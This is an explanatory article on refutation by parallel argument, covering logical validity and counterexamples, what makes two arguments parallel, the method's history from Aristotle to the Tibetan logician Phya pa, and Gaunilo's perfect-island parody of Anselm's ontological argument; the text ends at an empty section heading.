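# Testing an argument by making the same argument about a different subject

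## Refuting an argument by making the same argument about something else

In a refutation by parallel argument, a critic keeps the structure of an argument, changes its subject, and points out that the result is unacceptable. Suppose someone argues that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is legal. A critic replies that driving without a seat belt should then be legal too, because it is no more dangerous than hang gliding, which is legal. Anyone who accepts the first argument but still wants the law to require seat belts needs to explain why the second argument fails. The example comes from Juthe's *Refutation by Parallel Argument* (2008), a philosophical study of the method.

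The target argument is the one being challenged, here the argument about marijuana. The argument about seat belts is a parallel argument, which has the same structure as the target but a different subject. A parody is a parallel argument whose author intends the conclusion to be obviously false.

### Valid arguments and counterexamples

An argument consists of premises, which are the statements someone offers as reasons, and a conclusion, which is the statement those reasons are there to support. In teaching notes from Lander University, a psychologist reasons about "self-actualised" people, meaning people who have fulfilled their potential:

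1. Some procrastinators are lazy.
2. No self-actualised people are lazy.
3. Therefore, some self-actualised people are not procrastinators.

All three statements sound reasonable, which makes it hard to see whether the third follows from the other two. A change of subject makes it easy:

1. Some animals are cats.
2. No dogs are cats.
3. Therefore, some dogs are not animals.

Here the premises are true and the conclusion is false. An argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false, so the argument about dogs is invalid. Replacing the subject terms with placeholders shows that it has the same form as the psychologist's argument: some P are M, no S are M, therefore some S are not P. Since this form can lead from true premises to a false conclusion, it doesn't guarantee the psychologist's conclusion either. Logicians call the argument about dogs a counterexample.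 According to the notes, a critic can build one by picking a false conclusion, putting its two terms into the premises, and then looking for a linking term (here "cats") that makes both premises true.

A sound argument is a valid argument with true premises, so its conclusion must be true. An unsound argument can also have a true conclusion. Boger's *Aristotle's Treatment of Fallacious Reasoning in Sophistical Refutations and Prior Analytics* (1997) gives an example: if two is prime then three is prime; three is prime; therefore two is prime. Replacing "prime" with "odd" gives true premises and the false conclusion that two is odd, so the original argument is invalid, even though two is prime. Refuting an argument removes one reason to believe its conclusion but leaves open whether the conclusion is true.

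The critic also has to copy all of the structure that the target argument relies on. As Boger notes, a single pattern can have both valid and invalid instances. For example, every argument with two premises fits the pattern "A; B; therefore C". Any number of absurd arguments fit it too, but none of them counts against a valid argument with the same pattern. How much structure two arguments must share to count as parallel is disputed.

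### Arguments that only make their conclusions probable

Many good arguments are not valid and do not need to be. Juthe gives the example of arguing that a girl called Jane has measles because she is covered in red spots and has a fever. Other illnesses also cause spots and fever, so the premises could be true and the conclusion false. Pointing this out shows that the argument is invalid, but the premises may still make measles likely.

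One could make the doctor's argument valid by adding the premise that everybody with red spots and a fever has measles, but that premise is false, and the doctor never relied on it. To damage the original argument, a critic has to show that its premises give weak support to its conclusion. Suppose the critic says, "People with brain tumours are often tired and have headaches. Jane is tired and has a headache, so Jane has a brain tumour." This is a bad argument, and it shows that matching the symptoms of a disease is not enough to make the disease probable. The doctor can answer that, where measles is common, a large share of people with spots and a fever have it, while very few people with headaches have tumours. If that is true, the comparison doesn't refute the measles argument, which is supported by how often people with these symptoms have measles as well as by the match of symptoms.

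The doctor's answer depends on a relevant difference, which is a difference between the two subjects that makes a premise or an inference hold for one and fail for the other. A premise carries over when it is as well supported for the new subject as for the old.

*Constructing and Appraising Arguments*, a textbook chapter from the University of Southern Queensland, notes that arguments of this weaker kind are more common. Most disputed arguments are of this kind because people argue about the future, causes and things they have not observed, where the evidence seldom guarantees a conclusion. *Refutation by Analogy*, a chapter of a Pima Open logic textbook, concludes that a parallel argument cannot decisively refute such an argument. The refutation is only as strong as the analogy between the two arguments, which is always open to further debate.

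### The steps of the method

In one of Juthe's examples, someone argues that there are probably no moral principles, because even rational people disagree about what they are. The critic responds to this argument in five steps.

1. Isolate the structure. People do not agree about the details of something, so it probably does not exist.
2. Replace the subject. People do not agree about the exact heights of mountains, so mountains probably have no height.
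3. Check each premise for the new subject. Measurements of mountains do differ, so the premise is true.
4. Judge the new conclusion. Mountains plainly have heights.
5. Infer a flaw in the target. Disagreement alone is too little to show that moral principles do not exist.

For Juthe, the strength of such a refutation depends on how clearly the two arguments are parallel, and how clearly the parallel argument has true premises and a false conclusion. In the mountain example, the premises are very clearly true and the conclusion very clearly false, but the parallel is less clear. People who disagree about a mountain's height can survey it again, and they usually differ only by metres, whereas people who disagree about morality have no agreed way to measure who is right and may differ about everything. The critic has still shown that an argument from disagreement needs a further premise, though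 one may be available.

The last step needs the most care because "a flaw" can mean several things. In *On Proving Too Much*, Mizrahi distinguishes three charges a critic might make. If the target argument is valid, the charge is that one of its premises is false. If its premises are true, the charge is that it is invalid. If it is meant only to make its conclusion likely, the charge is that its reasons are inconclusive.

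Mizrahi infers that the target argument has a false premise because the parallel argument has one, but a shared form does not justify that inference. For example, one could argue that all whales are mammals, all mammals breathe air, and therefore all whales breathe air. Replacing "whales" with "trout" gives an argument of the same valid form with a false conclusion. One of its premises must therefore be false, and the false one is that all trout are mammals, which doesn't imply anything about whales. The inference back to the target works only if whatever supported the original premise supports the new one equally well, so the third step cannot be skipped.

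An argument proves too much when its reasoning would also prove something known to be false. The blogger Scott Alexander gives an example in Slate Star Codex's *Proving Too Much* (2013). Someone argues that nobody can be an atheist, since God's existence can't be disproved. By that reasoning, nobody could disbelieve in Bigfoot, the ape-like creature of North American legend, since his existence can't be disproved either.

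Alexander values the tactic for its speed. He describes dismissing an intricate argument against abortion in about five seconds, without settling what it means to "will" something about the past. Readers of Slate Star Codex pointed out in the comments that such an objection shows that an argument is flawed but not where the flaw is. A critic who cannot locate the flaw also cannot tell whether a small repair would remove it. Another reader questioned the Bigfoot example because investigators can test alleged hair samples and footprints but have no comparable test for a deity. If failed searches count as evidence against Bigfoot, then "it is impossible to disprove" is a weaker claim about him than about God.

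### Replies open to the defender

A defender can deny that the parallel argument has the same structure as the target. Juthe quotes an exchange about the philosopher Richard Swinburne's argument for the soul, as reconstructed by the metaphysician Ted Sider. Necessarily, if I continue to exist without any of my present matter, then I have a soul; possibly, I do continue to exist without it; therefore, I have a soul. Sider gives this parallel: necessarily, if something is a bachelor, then it is unmarried; possibly, Bill Clinton is a bachelor; therefore, Bill Clinton is unmarried. Clinton is married, so the form is invalid.

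A defender could answer that this misstates the first premise, which was meant to be the stronger claim that anything *capable* of surviving without its matter already has a soul. The argument is then valid. The matching premise about Clinton, that anyone capable of being a bachelor is already unmarried, is false, so the parody no longer refutes the argument. But the defender now has to give a reason to believe the stronger premise.

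Another reply is to grant that the two arguments have the same structure but deny that a premise true of the original subject is also true of the new one. Pima Open reproduces a poster by Iowans for Public Education, a group that opposes school vouchers, which let parents spend public money on private schooling. The poster shows a well-to-do woman who finds the local parks not good enough for her children and wants tax money to pay for a country club. Supporters of vouchers can reply that schooling affects a child's prospects far more than recreation does, and that families therefore have a claim to choose their children's schooling but no such claim for parks. This reply works only if the original argument relied on the importance of schooling. If the argument was only that taxpayers may take back their share of any public service they do not use, the difference between schools and parks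 does not answer the parody.

Finally, the defender can accept the parallel conclusion that was supposed to be absurd. The philosopher Harry Gensler argued that a consistent person who thinks abortion is normally permissible must consent to the idea of having been aborted, and that people do not consent to this. Bryan Wilson made the same argument about contraception. People also do not consent to the idea of their conception having been prevented, so by the same reasoning contraception would normally be wrong. Juthe, who discusses the exchange, expects most people to reject that conclusion. Someone who already opposes contraception will not reject it, so Wilson's argument does not refute Gensler's for that person. A defender who accepts the conclusion only to save the target argument is in a worse position, because they must now support two unpopular claims instead of one.

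### Indifference and expected value

Many of the arguments that critics parody take premises from two rules about probability and value. One is the principle of indifference, which assigns possibilities equal probability when nothing favours one over another. Someone who knows only that a die has six faces has no reason to expect a four rather than a two, so each face gets a probability of 1/6 and an even number gets 1/2. The result depends on how one lists the possibilities. A person who lists only "a six" and "some other number", and treats these alike, gets 1/2 for a six. The same reasoning gives every lottery ticket an even chance of winning the jackpot, since it either wins or loses.

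Expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If a bet pays $12 when a die shows six and nothing otherwise, its expected value is (1/6 × $12) + (5/6 × $0) = $2. Someone who made the bet many times would gain on average if it cost $1 and lose on average if it cost $3. A large enough prize can make up for a very small probability. For example, one chance in a million of winning $12 million has an expected value of $12, six times that of the bet on the die.

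### History of the practice

In the fourth century BC, Aristotle changed the terms of arguments to show that certain pairs of premises don't support any conclusion relating the two terms they don't share. He used contrasting cases, and Boger warns against reading the modern counterexample into his work. For example, "all men are animals" and "no horse is a man" don't establish whether horses are animals. All horses are animals, but if we replace horses with stones, the premises remain true and no stone is an animal. The two cases together rule out every conclusion about how the unshared terms are related, whereas a modern counterexample rules out only one.

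The Mohists, a philosophical and religious movement in China's Warring States period (479–221 BC, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008), also studied parallel reasoning. *The Zhou Puzzle* (Liu and Sun, 2025) examines their practice of setting sentences side by side. For example, a white horse is a horse, and riding a white horse is riding a horse. But although a robber is a person, the Mohists held that killing a robber is not killing a person. They cautioned that "the parallelism of propositions is valid only as far as it reaches."

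The eleventh-century monk Gaunilo answered Anselm's proof of God with a parallel proof of a perfect island. Twelfth-century logicians called such a counter-argument an *instantia*, and late in that century they used it to win debates whether or not the two arguments shared a flaw. By the nineteenth century, English-language handbooks of logic and rhetoric included "proving too much". Mizrahi quotes several, including an 1879 manual with the maxim "he that proves too much, proves nothing".

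Phya pa Chos kyi seng ge, a twelfth-century Tibetan Buddhist logician, made the most elaborate use of the method. He wrote dialogues in which one speaker answers everything with a parallel from an unrelated domain. Hugon (2008), in *Arguments by Parallels in the Epistemological Works of Phya pa*, counts at least 65 of these parallels in a single treatise. In one, an opponent holds that inference cannot give knowledge of the truth, because it is mistaken about the concept through which it grasps its object. Phya pa retorts that, by the same reasoning, a sprout could not cause anyone to see it, because it comes after the seed. But a sprout can come after its seed and still cause a later perception, just as an inference can be mistaken about one thing and correct about another.

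In a longer dialogue, Phya pa argues with a follower of the Mīmāṃsā school of Indian philosophy, which holds that every valid cognition makes its own validity certain. He answers that every cognition free of concepts is then a perception, a thesis he does not believe, and he turns each objection to it against the opponent's own thesis. The opponent objects that seeing two moons is free of concepts but is not a perception, since there is only one moon. Phya pa replies that someone who sees a distant fire and wonders whether a magician conjured it has a valid cognition but is not certain of its validity. The opponent denies that this cognition is valid, so Phya pa denies that the sight of two moons is free of concepts, and the opponent has to explain why that denial fails.

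Hugon finds Phya pa's closing step in this exchange weak because it relies on his own definition of what it takes for a cognition to make its validity certain, which the Mīmāṃsā philosophers had no reason to accept. The step looks more secure than it is because it parallels an uncontroversial one about the two moons.

The respondent in the dialogues also has a standard way to win, which is to accept the conclusion his opponent thinks is absurd. In one dialogue, Phya pa observes that proving there is smoke in a kitchen does not prove that there is smoke from a mountain in the kitchen. His opponent offers a parallel he thinks is equally absurd, that denying there is smoke in a river would mean denying that there is smoke from a mountain in the river. But that is true, since where there is no smoke there is no smoke from a mountain. Phya pa gives his usual answer, "since we admit that, how is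 it similar?" He wins all these exchanges, whichever part he plays. Phya pa wrote his opponents' answers as well as his own, and Hugon has no evidence that anyone in Phya pa's time held such debates aloud.

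## What makes two arguments parallel

A parody refutes its target only if the two arguments are parallel, and philosophers disagree about what that requires. In the simplest cases, such as the psychologist's argument and the argument about cats and dogs, the two share a form that a logician can write with letters. Most parallel arguments in ordinary debate share something looser that standard systems of logic have no symbols for.

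### Keeping the core of an argument

In *Logical Analogies*, Govier (1985) says that a critic makes a parallel argument by keeping the core of the original and varying what is inessential. One of her examples comes from Penelope Leach, a British doctor who opposed group child care for children under three. Defenders of group care pointed out that toddlers adapt to it and develop normally. Leach replied that a thirteen-year-old girl who has to run the household after her mother's death will also adapt and develop, yet nobody concludes that this is good for her. The core is the step from "children adapt to this" to "this is acceptable for them". Logicians build argument forms from words like "all", "if" and "not", not from words like "adapt" and "acceptable", so Govier concludes that the connection between premises and conclusion can be general without being formal in the logician's sense.

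She takes another example from the philosopher Stanley Cavell's reply to Charles Stevenson, a noncognitivist, who thought that moral judgements express attitudes and do not state facts. Stevenson imagined two adolescents arguing about free love, one oversexed and emotionally independent, the other undersexed and dependent. They might never agree, and Stevenson inferred from this that ethics has no definitive method of proof. Cavell replaced ethics with biology. If the same two people argued for ever about whether humans descend from apes, nobody would infer that biology has no definitive method of proof.

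Cavell takes the core of Stevenson's argument to be the inference that, because two badly matched people fail to agree, no method could settle the question. A defender of Stevenson can answer that this leaves out his main reason. Stevenson thought that people could agree on every relevant fact about free love and still disagree, because their attitudes differ. But someone who accepts all the fossil and genetic evidence has nothing left to dispute about human descent. If Stevenson's reason is part of the core, the argument about biology is not parallel to his.

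Govier gives no rule for finding the core. She compares recognising it to seeing that a blue circle and a red circle have the same shape, and she argues that formal logic needs the same skill. For example, this argument is valid: "Joe is famous; anyone who is famous is rich; therefore, Joe is rich." Another argument has similar wording: "Sherlock Holmes is fictional; anyone who is fictional is real; therefore, Sherlock Holmes is real." Govier expects most philosophers to deny that the two have the same form, because "fictional" and "real" do not describe a person in the way that "famous" and "rich" do. One could instead say that the forms match and that the false second premise explains the false conclusion. Putting the arguments into symbols cannot settle the question, because anyone who does so must first decide whether the forms match.

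### Arguments about arguments

Woods and Hudak (1989), in *By Parity of Reasoning*, treat such comparisons as meta-arguments, which are arguments about other arguments. Their scheme has four steps:

1. Argument A has a deep structure that fixes how its premises bear on its conclusion.
2. Argument B has the same deep structure.
3. Therefore, B's premises bear on B's conclusion in the same way.
4. So A and B are good or bad arguments together.

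The shared verdict may be that both arguments are valid, both are strong, or both are worthless. The arguments can still differ in whether their premises are true, as they did for whales and trout.

Woods and Hudak think people turn to such comparisons when a debate has reached a stand-off, in which each side finds the other's premises irrelevant or question-begging. Their main example is Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1971 thought experiment. You wake up to find that music lovers have kidnapped you and connected an unconscious violinist to your kidneys, and he will die if you disconnect him. Thomson expected readers to agree that you may disconnect him, and argued that a woman pregnant because of rape may likewise end the pregnancy.

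Woods and Hudak write out the deep structure of the violinist case. One person's life depends on another, who did not consent. The dependency may last indefinitely. It severely restricts the second person's movement, invades their privacy, exposes them to ridicule and threatens their livelihood. Therefore, the second person may end the dependency. Woods and Hudak object that pregnancy does not last indefinitely and in general does not have these effects. A critic could delete the conditions that pregnancy fails to meet, but those conditions may be why disconnecting the violinist seemed permissible. The description has to be general enough to fit both cases but detailed enough to support the conclusion.

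Juthe reads the same example differently. Thomson's opponents rely on the premise that a person's right to life outweighs another person's right to decide what happens to her body, and Juthe treats the violinist case as a counterexample to it. On that reading, the case only has to involve the two rights, because the premise makes no exception for long or burdensome dependencies. Other differences between the violinist case and abortion matter once a defender narrows the premise. Juthe mentions that a defender might say that disconnecting the violinist seems to let him die, whereas abortion brings about a death, or that the violinist is a stranger, whereas parents have duties to their children. How much two arguments must share therefore depends on what the critic is trying to show.

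The comparison can also support an argument. Finocchiaro (2007), in *Arguments, Meta-arguments, and Metadialogues*, uses "refutation by logical analogy" only for comparisons made against an argument, but notes that arguments by parity of reasoning can also show that an argument is good because a parallel one is. He reproduces a 1952 US Supreme Court opinion on whether the First Amendment, which protects free expression, covers films. One side argued that it does not, because film-making is a large business run for profit. The court answered that books, newspapers and magazines are also sold for profit, and the First Amendment protects them. This refutes the argument from profit. To show that the amendment does protect films, one would also have to argue that films resemble books in whatever justifies protecting books.

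Alhambra (2022), in *Argumentation by Analogy and Weighing of Reasons*, finds a gap in the account of Woods and Hudak. During an economic crisis, NATO's secretary general urged European governments not to cut defence spending, since Europe had to be prepared for new conflicts. The Spanish writer Miguel Pasquau reworded the appeal to say that Europe should not cut education spending, since it needs people with the knowledge to compete in a global economy. Suppose that both arguments are good, but that Europe's need to control its deficit is a stronger reason to cut education spending than Pasquau's reason is not to. Then the argument about education has true premises and the same structure as a good argument, but its conclusion is false. Alhambra's solution is that a parallel carries over only the claim that the premises are *a reason* for the conclusion, and other reasons may outweigh that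 reason.

Before blaming the structure that a parody shares with its target, a critic has to check that the parody's absurd conclusion is not false because of some strong opposing reason that is absent from the target. For example, if I promised to go to the cinema, I should normally go. If a friend has just had an accident and needs me at the hospital, it is no longer true that I should go to the cinema, but this doesn't show that promises give no reason to act.

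### Matching the parts one by one

In Juthe's account of parallel arguments, each part of one argument that bears on the verdict has a counterpart in the other. He denies that the two arguments must also share a logical form. Two parts are counterparts when they stand in the same relation to the rest of their own arguments. In his example about mountains, disagreement about heights is related to the existence of heights as disagreement about moral principles is to the existence of moral principles. The refutation is conclusive if the matched parts settle that the parallel argument is bad, and probable if they only make this likely.

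Deciding which relations matter still takes judgement, since any two things are related in countless ways. Juthe accepts this, but replies that people who look for a shared principle need the same judgement, and that it is easier to exercise on a concrete case.

His evidence against shared form is an exchange about the existence of God. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick stated the following argument without endorsing it:

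1. I always have most reason to do whatever will make me happiest in the long run.
2. I always have most reason to do what morality requires.
3. Unless something like a god governs the universe morally, what would make me happiest sometimes differs from what morality requires.
4. Therefore, something like a god governs the universe morally.

J. L. Mackie compared Sidgwick's argument to the reasoning of a general. If the enemy is advancing in overwhelming strength, the general's army must withdraw or be wiped out. He must not let it be wiped out, but he must not withdraw either, because that would let down his allies. He concludes that the enemy is not advancing in overwhelming strength. The general's argument is invalid, because things that must not happen sometimes do. Sidgwick's is valid, so the two arguments differ in form, but they seem to make the same mistake. Juthe infers that Sidgwick's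 argument has a hidden premise, which is false, that we can settle a question of fact by asking what it would be rational to do.

That diagnosis cannot be quite right, because a valid argument does not need a further premise. More plausibly, nobody is entitled to believe both of Sidgwick's first two premises before finding out whether the universe has a moral government, just as the general cannot rule out both retreat and defeat before finding out where the enemy is. So the parody shows that the premises lack support. It also shows that parallel arguments can differ in logical form, though Govier could still say that these two share a core, the inference from what one ought to do to how things are.

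A parallel argument need not have an absurd conclusion. Juthe cites a reply to David Hume by the philosopher Michael Huemer. Hume observed that a table seems to shrink as we walk away from it, although the real table stays the same size. If things are always as they appear when we are directly aware of them, then we are not directly aware of the real table. Huemer pointed out that what we are directly aware of also seems to be the real table. By the same premise, it is the real table. Since the two conclusions contradict each other and Hume's observations are hard to deny, the premise that both arguments share is the most likely to be false.

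### Other ways to refute an argument

Juthe compares refutation by parallel argument with two other methods, which he takes from a textbook by Edward Damer. In Damer's example, someone calls a college orchestra's performance of a Mahler symphony terrible because the orchestra did not play it as Mahler intended. One method is to state the principle behind the argument, that no performance can be good if it departs from the composer's intention. Few people would accept this once it is written down. The other is to give a counterexample to the principle, such as a much-admired performance that ignores the composer's markings. A critic using a parallel argument could reply that every production of *Hamlet* with a woman as Ophelia must then be terrible, because Shakespeare wrote the part for a boy.

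Counterexamples work best against arguments with an explicit general premise, though a defender can often amend the premise and keep the argument. They do little against an argument that only makes its conclusion probable, because its author already admits exceptions. A parallel argument works against both kinds, and the critic doesn't have to formulate a principle that both sides accept.

The disadvantage is that the defender can reply by pointing to any difference at all. When Sweden was considering wider powers to monitor internet use, a local newspaper answered the claim that only people with something to hide need privacy. It asked why most of us lock the toilet door. A supporter of monitoring can reply that using a toilet is nothing like using the internet. If an opponent is likely to answer this way, Juthe recommends presenting the same case as a counterexample to the principle that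 people with nothing to hide should not mind being watched. The supporter then has to amend the principle by saying which difference matters and why.

### Massey's asymmetry thesis

In 1975 the logician Gerald Massey argued that we can prove arguments valid by their form but cannot prove them invalid by their form. This became known as the asymmetry thesis. It threatens any refutation that works by exhibiting an invalid form, because one argument can have several forms at once. Take a valid argument:

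1. All squares are rectangles.
2. All rectangles have four sides.
3. Therefore, all squares have four sides.

The argument about squares has the form "all A are B, all B are C, therefore all A are C". That form is valid, so the argument is valid too. But replacing each sentence with a letter gives "p, q, therefore r", an invalid pattern that every argument with two premises fits. A counterexample to that pattern doesn't make the argument about squares invalid, because an argument needs only one valid form to be valid. To prove it invalid, a critic would have to show that it has no valid form.

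"P, q, therefore r" is an obviously careless description. Massey also had an example with a well-known fallacy, which Finocchiaro discusses:

1. If God created something, then God created everything.
2. God created everything.
3. Therefore, God created something.

Massey's argument has the form "if p then q; q; therefore p", which logicians call affirming the consequent. The form is invalid, because even if it is always cold when it snows, it can be cold without snowing. Massey's argument is still valid, because its conclusion follows from the second premise alone, as long as at least one thing exists. Replacing whole sentences with letters hides this, because it removes the connection between "everything" and "something".

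One reply is that we can often prove invalidity without mentioning forms. Finocchiaro imagines a geography student who argues that Las Vegas is not the capital of Nevada, and that if Reno is the capital then Las Vegas is not, so Reno is the capital. The premises are true and the conclusion is false, since the capital is Carson City. Someone who did not know this could still prove the argument invalid, without changing its subject, by imagining that a third town is the capital, which would make both premises true and the conclusion false. Massey accepted that an argument with true premises and a false conclusion is invalid, but thought this trivial because it does not depend on logical theory.

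The Dutch logician Erik Krabbe, whose view Finocchiaro adopts, replied that a critic who appeals to form must show that the argument has the form, that the form is invalid, and that the form captures the gist of the argument, meaning whatever was supposed to make it valid. Affirming the consequent captures everything that was supposed to make the student's argument about Reno valid, but it leaves out what makes Massey's argument about God valid. Krabbe's reply saves the method, but the critic still has to make the kind of judgement Govier described about what the core of an argument is.

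Other logicians have looked for forms that do make arguments invalid. Bowles (1999), in *The Asymmetry Thesis and the Diversity of "Invalid" Argument-Forms*, reports one from Gary Iseminger, "p or not p; therefore, q and not q". Every argument of this form is invalid, because its premise must be true and its conclusion must be false, but hardly anyone argues this way. Bowles adds more common forms, such as "most x are y; therefore, this x is y". If most logic papers are too long, it follows only that this one probably is. Some arguments of this form are still valid. "Most bachelors are unmarried, so this bachelor is unmarried" is valid by the usual definition, because its conclusion cannot be false. Bowles claims that the form makes its *standard* instances, those without such special features, invalid, but he admits that he does not know how many kinds of special feature there are.

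The philosopher David Botting gives a more modest answer in *A good argument that bad arguments are bad*. "This argument has an invalid form, therefore it is invalid" is not a valid argument, but he holds that it can still be a good one. Showing that an argument has the form of a familiar fallacy gives a reason to think that it is invalid, and a defender can answer by pointing out the structure that the critic missed. His view fits how people use parallel arguments in debate, but it also means that the refutation stays open to challenge even when the parallel argument is a perfect counterexample to the form that the critic chose.

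### Whether more parallels make a stronger case

Philosophers also disagree about what kind of inference leads from the verdict on one argument to the verdict on the other. Finocchiaro separates this from the question of whether the argument being tested is deductive. A critic could argue deductively that an inductive argument is weak because it has the same structure as another weak argument.

Bruce Waller proposed a deductive account, which would treat Juthe's example as follows. We both reject the argument that, since people disagree about the heights of mountains, mountains have no height. Our most plausible reason for rejecting it is the principle that disagreement about the details of something doesn't show that the thing doesn't exist. The same is true of moral principles, so consistency requires us to reject the parallel argument against them.

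Juthe objects that people compare cases directly and often cannot state a principle that covers both. In Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, Cleanthes argues that the world resembles a machine and so had a designer. Philo replies that it resembles a plant just as much and so might have grown from a seed. They argue about which resemblance is closer, and neither appeals to a principle about what sorts of complexity need a designer.

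Botting (2017), in *The Cumulative Force of Analogies*, argues that anyone who calls some similarities relevant and others irrelevant is already committed to some general claim, even if they cannot say exactly what it is. People can follow a rule without being able to state it. For example, they inferred "I strolled" from "I strolled briskly" long before the philosopher Donald Davidson explained the logical form that makes this inference valid.

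Botting nevertheless rejects the deductive account, because he thinks further parallels can add force. If several deductive arguments support a conclusion, he says, it is only as acceptable as the best of them makes it, and the others matter only if that one fails. He thinks comparisons add up more as evidence does. If two known cases have a property because of different features, a new case that resembles both is generally more likely to have the property than one that resembles only one of them. He concludes that the inference is inductive, whereas Juthe considers it a distinct kind. Govier and others hold that when the comparison case can be invented, as Thomson's violinist was, adding more invented cases makes no difference. Botting once agreed with them but changed his mind after reading a later paper by Juthe. He concedes that his readers may not share his intuition.

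In a refutation, the value of a second parallel depends on what is wrong with the first. A defender may dismiss the comparison with mountains because surveyors can measure a mountain again. If the critic adds the lengths of rivers and the depths of lakes, the defender can give the same answer. The battle of Marathon is a better parallel because historians cannot go back and count the soldiers. They disagree about how many fought there, but some number did. The defender can still reply that somebody at Marathon could have counted the soldiers, whereas nobody could ever have counted or measured a moral principle. The critic would then need a parallel without that difference.

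### Unstated premises

People seldom state everything their arguments rely on, so a critic who wants to copy an argument first has to decide what is in it. Govier discusses a case where this is unclear. The American writer Norman Podhoretz argued that marijuana leads to heroin in a substantial number of cases, since almost all heroin addicts began by smoking marijuana. The philosopher Herbert Heidelberger replied that almost all heroin addicts began by drinking water, so water must be a dangerous drug. Govier thinks the reply casts doubt on the step from correlation to cause, even if Podhoretz never meant his argument to be valid.

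Suppose a town of 1,000 people has 10 heroin addicts, 9 of whom began with marijuana. If 900 people in the town have smoked marijuana, then 1% of the smokers are addicts (9 of 900), and so are 1% of the others (1 of 100), so marijuana makes no visible difference. If only 100 people have smoked it, then 9% of the smokers are addicts, compared with about 0.1% of the others (1 of 900). Podhoretz's stated premise is equally true in both cases, so Heidelberger is right that it is not enough to support the conclusion. But Podhoretz may also have assumed that most people do not smoke marijuana. The matching premise is false of water, which everybody drinks. That assumption makes his argument much better than the parody, although the argument still would not prove that marijuana causes addiction, since the same people may be drawn to both drugs.

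A critic can make almost any argument look absurd by leaving out enough of its detail. Suppose a drug company says its medicine works because patients who took it recovered more often than patients who took a placebo. A critic might describe this as "people did something and then got better, so it cured them", and reply that people who wear socks also recover from colds. The description fits the company's argument, just as "p, q, therefore r" fits the argument about squares. But it omits the comparison with the placebo, which was the company's evidence.

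Defenders can abuse unstated premises too. Woods and Hudak point out that anyone can make an invalid argument valid by adding the premise that if its premises are true then so is its conclusion. Even the argument about cats and dogs becomes valid if we add "if some animals are cats and no dogs are cats, then some dogs are not animals". But this premise is false, and only someone who already accepted the conclusion would believe it. An added premise helps only if there is some independent reason to believe it, as there would be for figures on how many people smoke marijuana.

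Woods and Hudak are more hopeful about arguments that nobody has fully stated. They think a good comparison can help people work out what the original argument was, because it brings out features neither side had thought to mention. For example, Heidelberger's parody of Podhoretz's argument leads us to ask how many people smoke marijuana without ever taking heroin, which Podhoretz's argument did not mention.

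## Anselm's proof of God and the perfect island

An ontological argument is an attempt to prove that God exists without relying on observation of the world. Anselm of Canterbury gave the best-known one in his *Proslogion* of about 1078, where he tried to show that the Fool of the Psalms, who says in his heart that there is no God, contradicts himself. Gaunilo, a Benedictine monk, soon answered with a *Reply on Behalf of the Fool*. Its best-known objection by far is a parallel argument about a "Lost Island", according to the encyclopedia article *Gaunilo (fl. 11th century)*.

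### The two arguments side by side

Anselm thinks of God as a being than which no greater can be conceived. For Anselm, something exists "in the understanding" when someone has it in mind.

| | Anselm | Gaunilo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | We understand the words "a being than which no greater can be conceived", so such a being exists at least in the understanding. | We understand the words "an island than which no greater island can be conceived", so such an island exists at least in the understanding. |
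| 2 | A being that also exists in reality is greater than one that exists only in the understanding. | An island that also exists in reality is a greater island than one that exists only in the understanding. |
| 3 | So if this being existed only in the understanding, we could conceive of a greater one, namely the same being existing in reality. | So if this island existed only in the understanding, we could conceive of a greater one, namely the same island existing in reality. |
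| 4 | But nobody can conceive of a being greater than one than which no greater can be conceived. | But nobody can conceive of an island greater than one than which no greater island can be conceived. |
| 5 | Therefore, this being exists in reality. | Therefore, this island exists in reality. |

*Gaunilo's reply to Anselm*, from the University of Notre Dame, summarises the objection. If Anselm's proof were sound, there would also be a sound proof that the greatest conceivable island exists. There is no such proof, so Anselm's is not sound. This reasoning is valid, and few people believe that such an island exists, so the dispute is about whether the island proof is as good as Anselm's.

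Graham Oppy's *Maydole on Ontological Arguments* compares Anselm's argument with the island argument premise by premise. Robert Maydole claimed in 2009 that some ontological arguments are sound and that the known parodies do not affect them. Maydole's reconstruction of Anselm has seven premises. Two are general claims that the island argument can use unchanged, such as that if we understand a description, the concept of whatever it refers to exists in the understanding. The other five mention greatness, and Oppy finds no reason to accept any of them for beings in general but not for islands. For example, if a real thing is greater than a merely possible one, other things being equal, it is hard to see why a real island would not be a greater island than a merely possible one.

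### Whether an island can be perfect

Anselm replied that if anyone could apply his reasoning to anything else, he would "give to him that Lost Island, never to be lost again" (translation quoted in Sutton 2015, *Biting Gaunilo's Bullet*). Anselm did not say which line of the island argument fails.

In 1974 Alvin Plantinga, an American philosopher with an ontological argument of his own, proposed that the description of the island is at fault, because the qualities that make an island great, such as its palm trees and coconuts, have no maximum. However many palm trees we imagine, we can imagine one more. Nothing could therefore be "the greatest conceivable island", just as nothing could be "the largest whole number". Knowledge, however, seems to have a maximum, since a being that knows every truth cannot know more.

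Several critics answered that more is not always better. Nicholas Everitt pointed out that extra coconuts would eventually become a nuisance. Brian Garrett (2013), defending Gaunilo, described the perfect island as one with ideally white sand and the ideal size, number of coconuts, and sea and air temperatures. Nothing can improve on an ideal amount, so these qualities do have a maximum. Garrett conceded that his description assumes exactly one ideal size, because islands of different sizes would have different ideal numbers of coconuts.

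Danielyan, in *On behalf of St Anselm* (2015), disputes Garrett's assumption that there is a single ideal size for an island. A size has to be ideal for something, and the ideal size for ten inhabitants is not the ideal size for 10,000. He argues that for any island ideally suited to N inhabitants, we can conceive of a greater one ideally suited to N+1. This step assumes that more inhabitants make an island greater, and anyone who prefers a quiet island will disagree. But Danielyan is right that Garrett gives no reason to believe in a single ideal size, since calling a size "ideal" does not show that only one size is ideal.

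Anselm's defenders face a similar problem if creating good worlds makes a being greater. For any being that creates N good worlds, we can conceive of one that creates N+1. The defenders can answer that greatness lies in being *able* to create any number of worlds. This answer is reasonable, but it relies on an account of what greatness is, which Maydole admits he cannot give.

Even if Plantinga is right that islands have no maximum greatness, a critic can run the parody on something else. Oppy suggests cities, horses, poems and human beings, and thinks physically embodied creatures work especially well. A creature's greatness presumably includes its knowledge, power and goodness, the qualities that are supposed to have a maximum in God. The parody would then prove, without any observation, that somewhere there is a physical creature so great that no physical creature could conceivably be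 greater. A defender might respond that a larger brain could always hold more knowledge, so embodied creatures have no maximum either. Plantinga's reply therefore identifies a relevant difference for islands, and perhaps for everything with a body, but it does not answer a parody about a being whose knowledge and power are already unlimited.

### AntiGod and the devil

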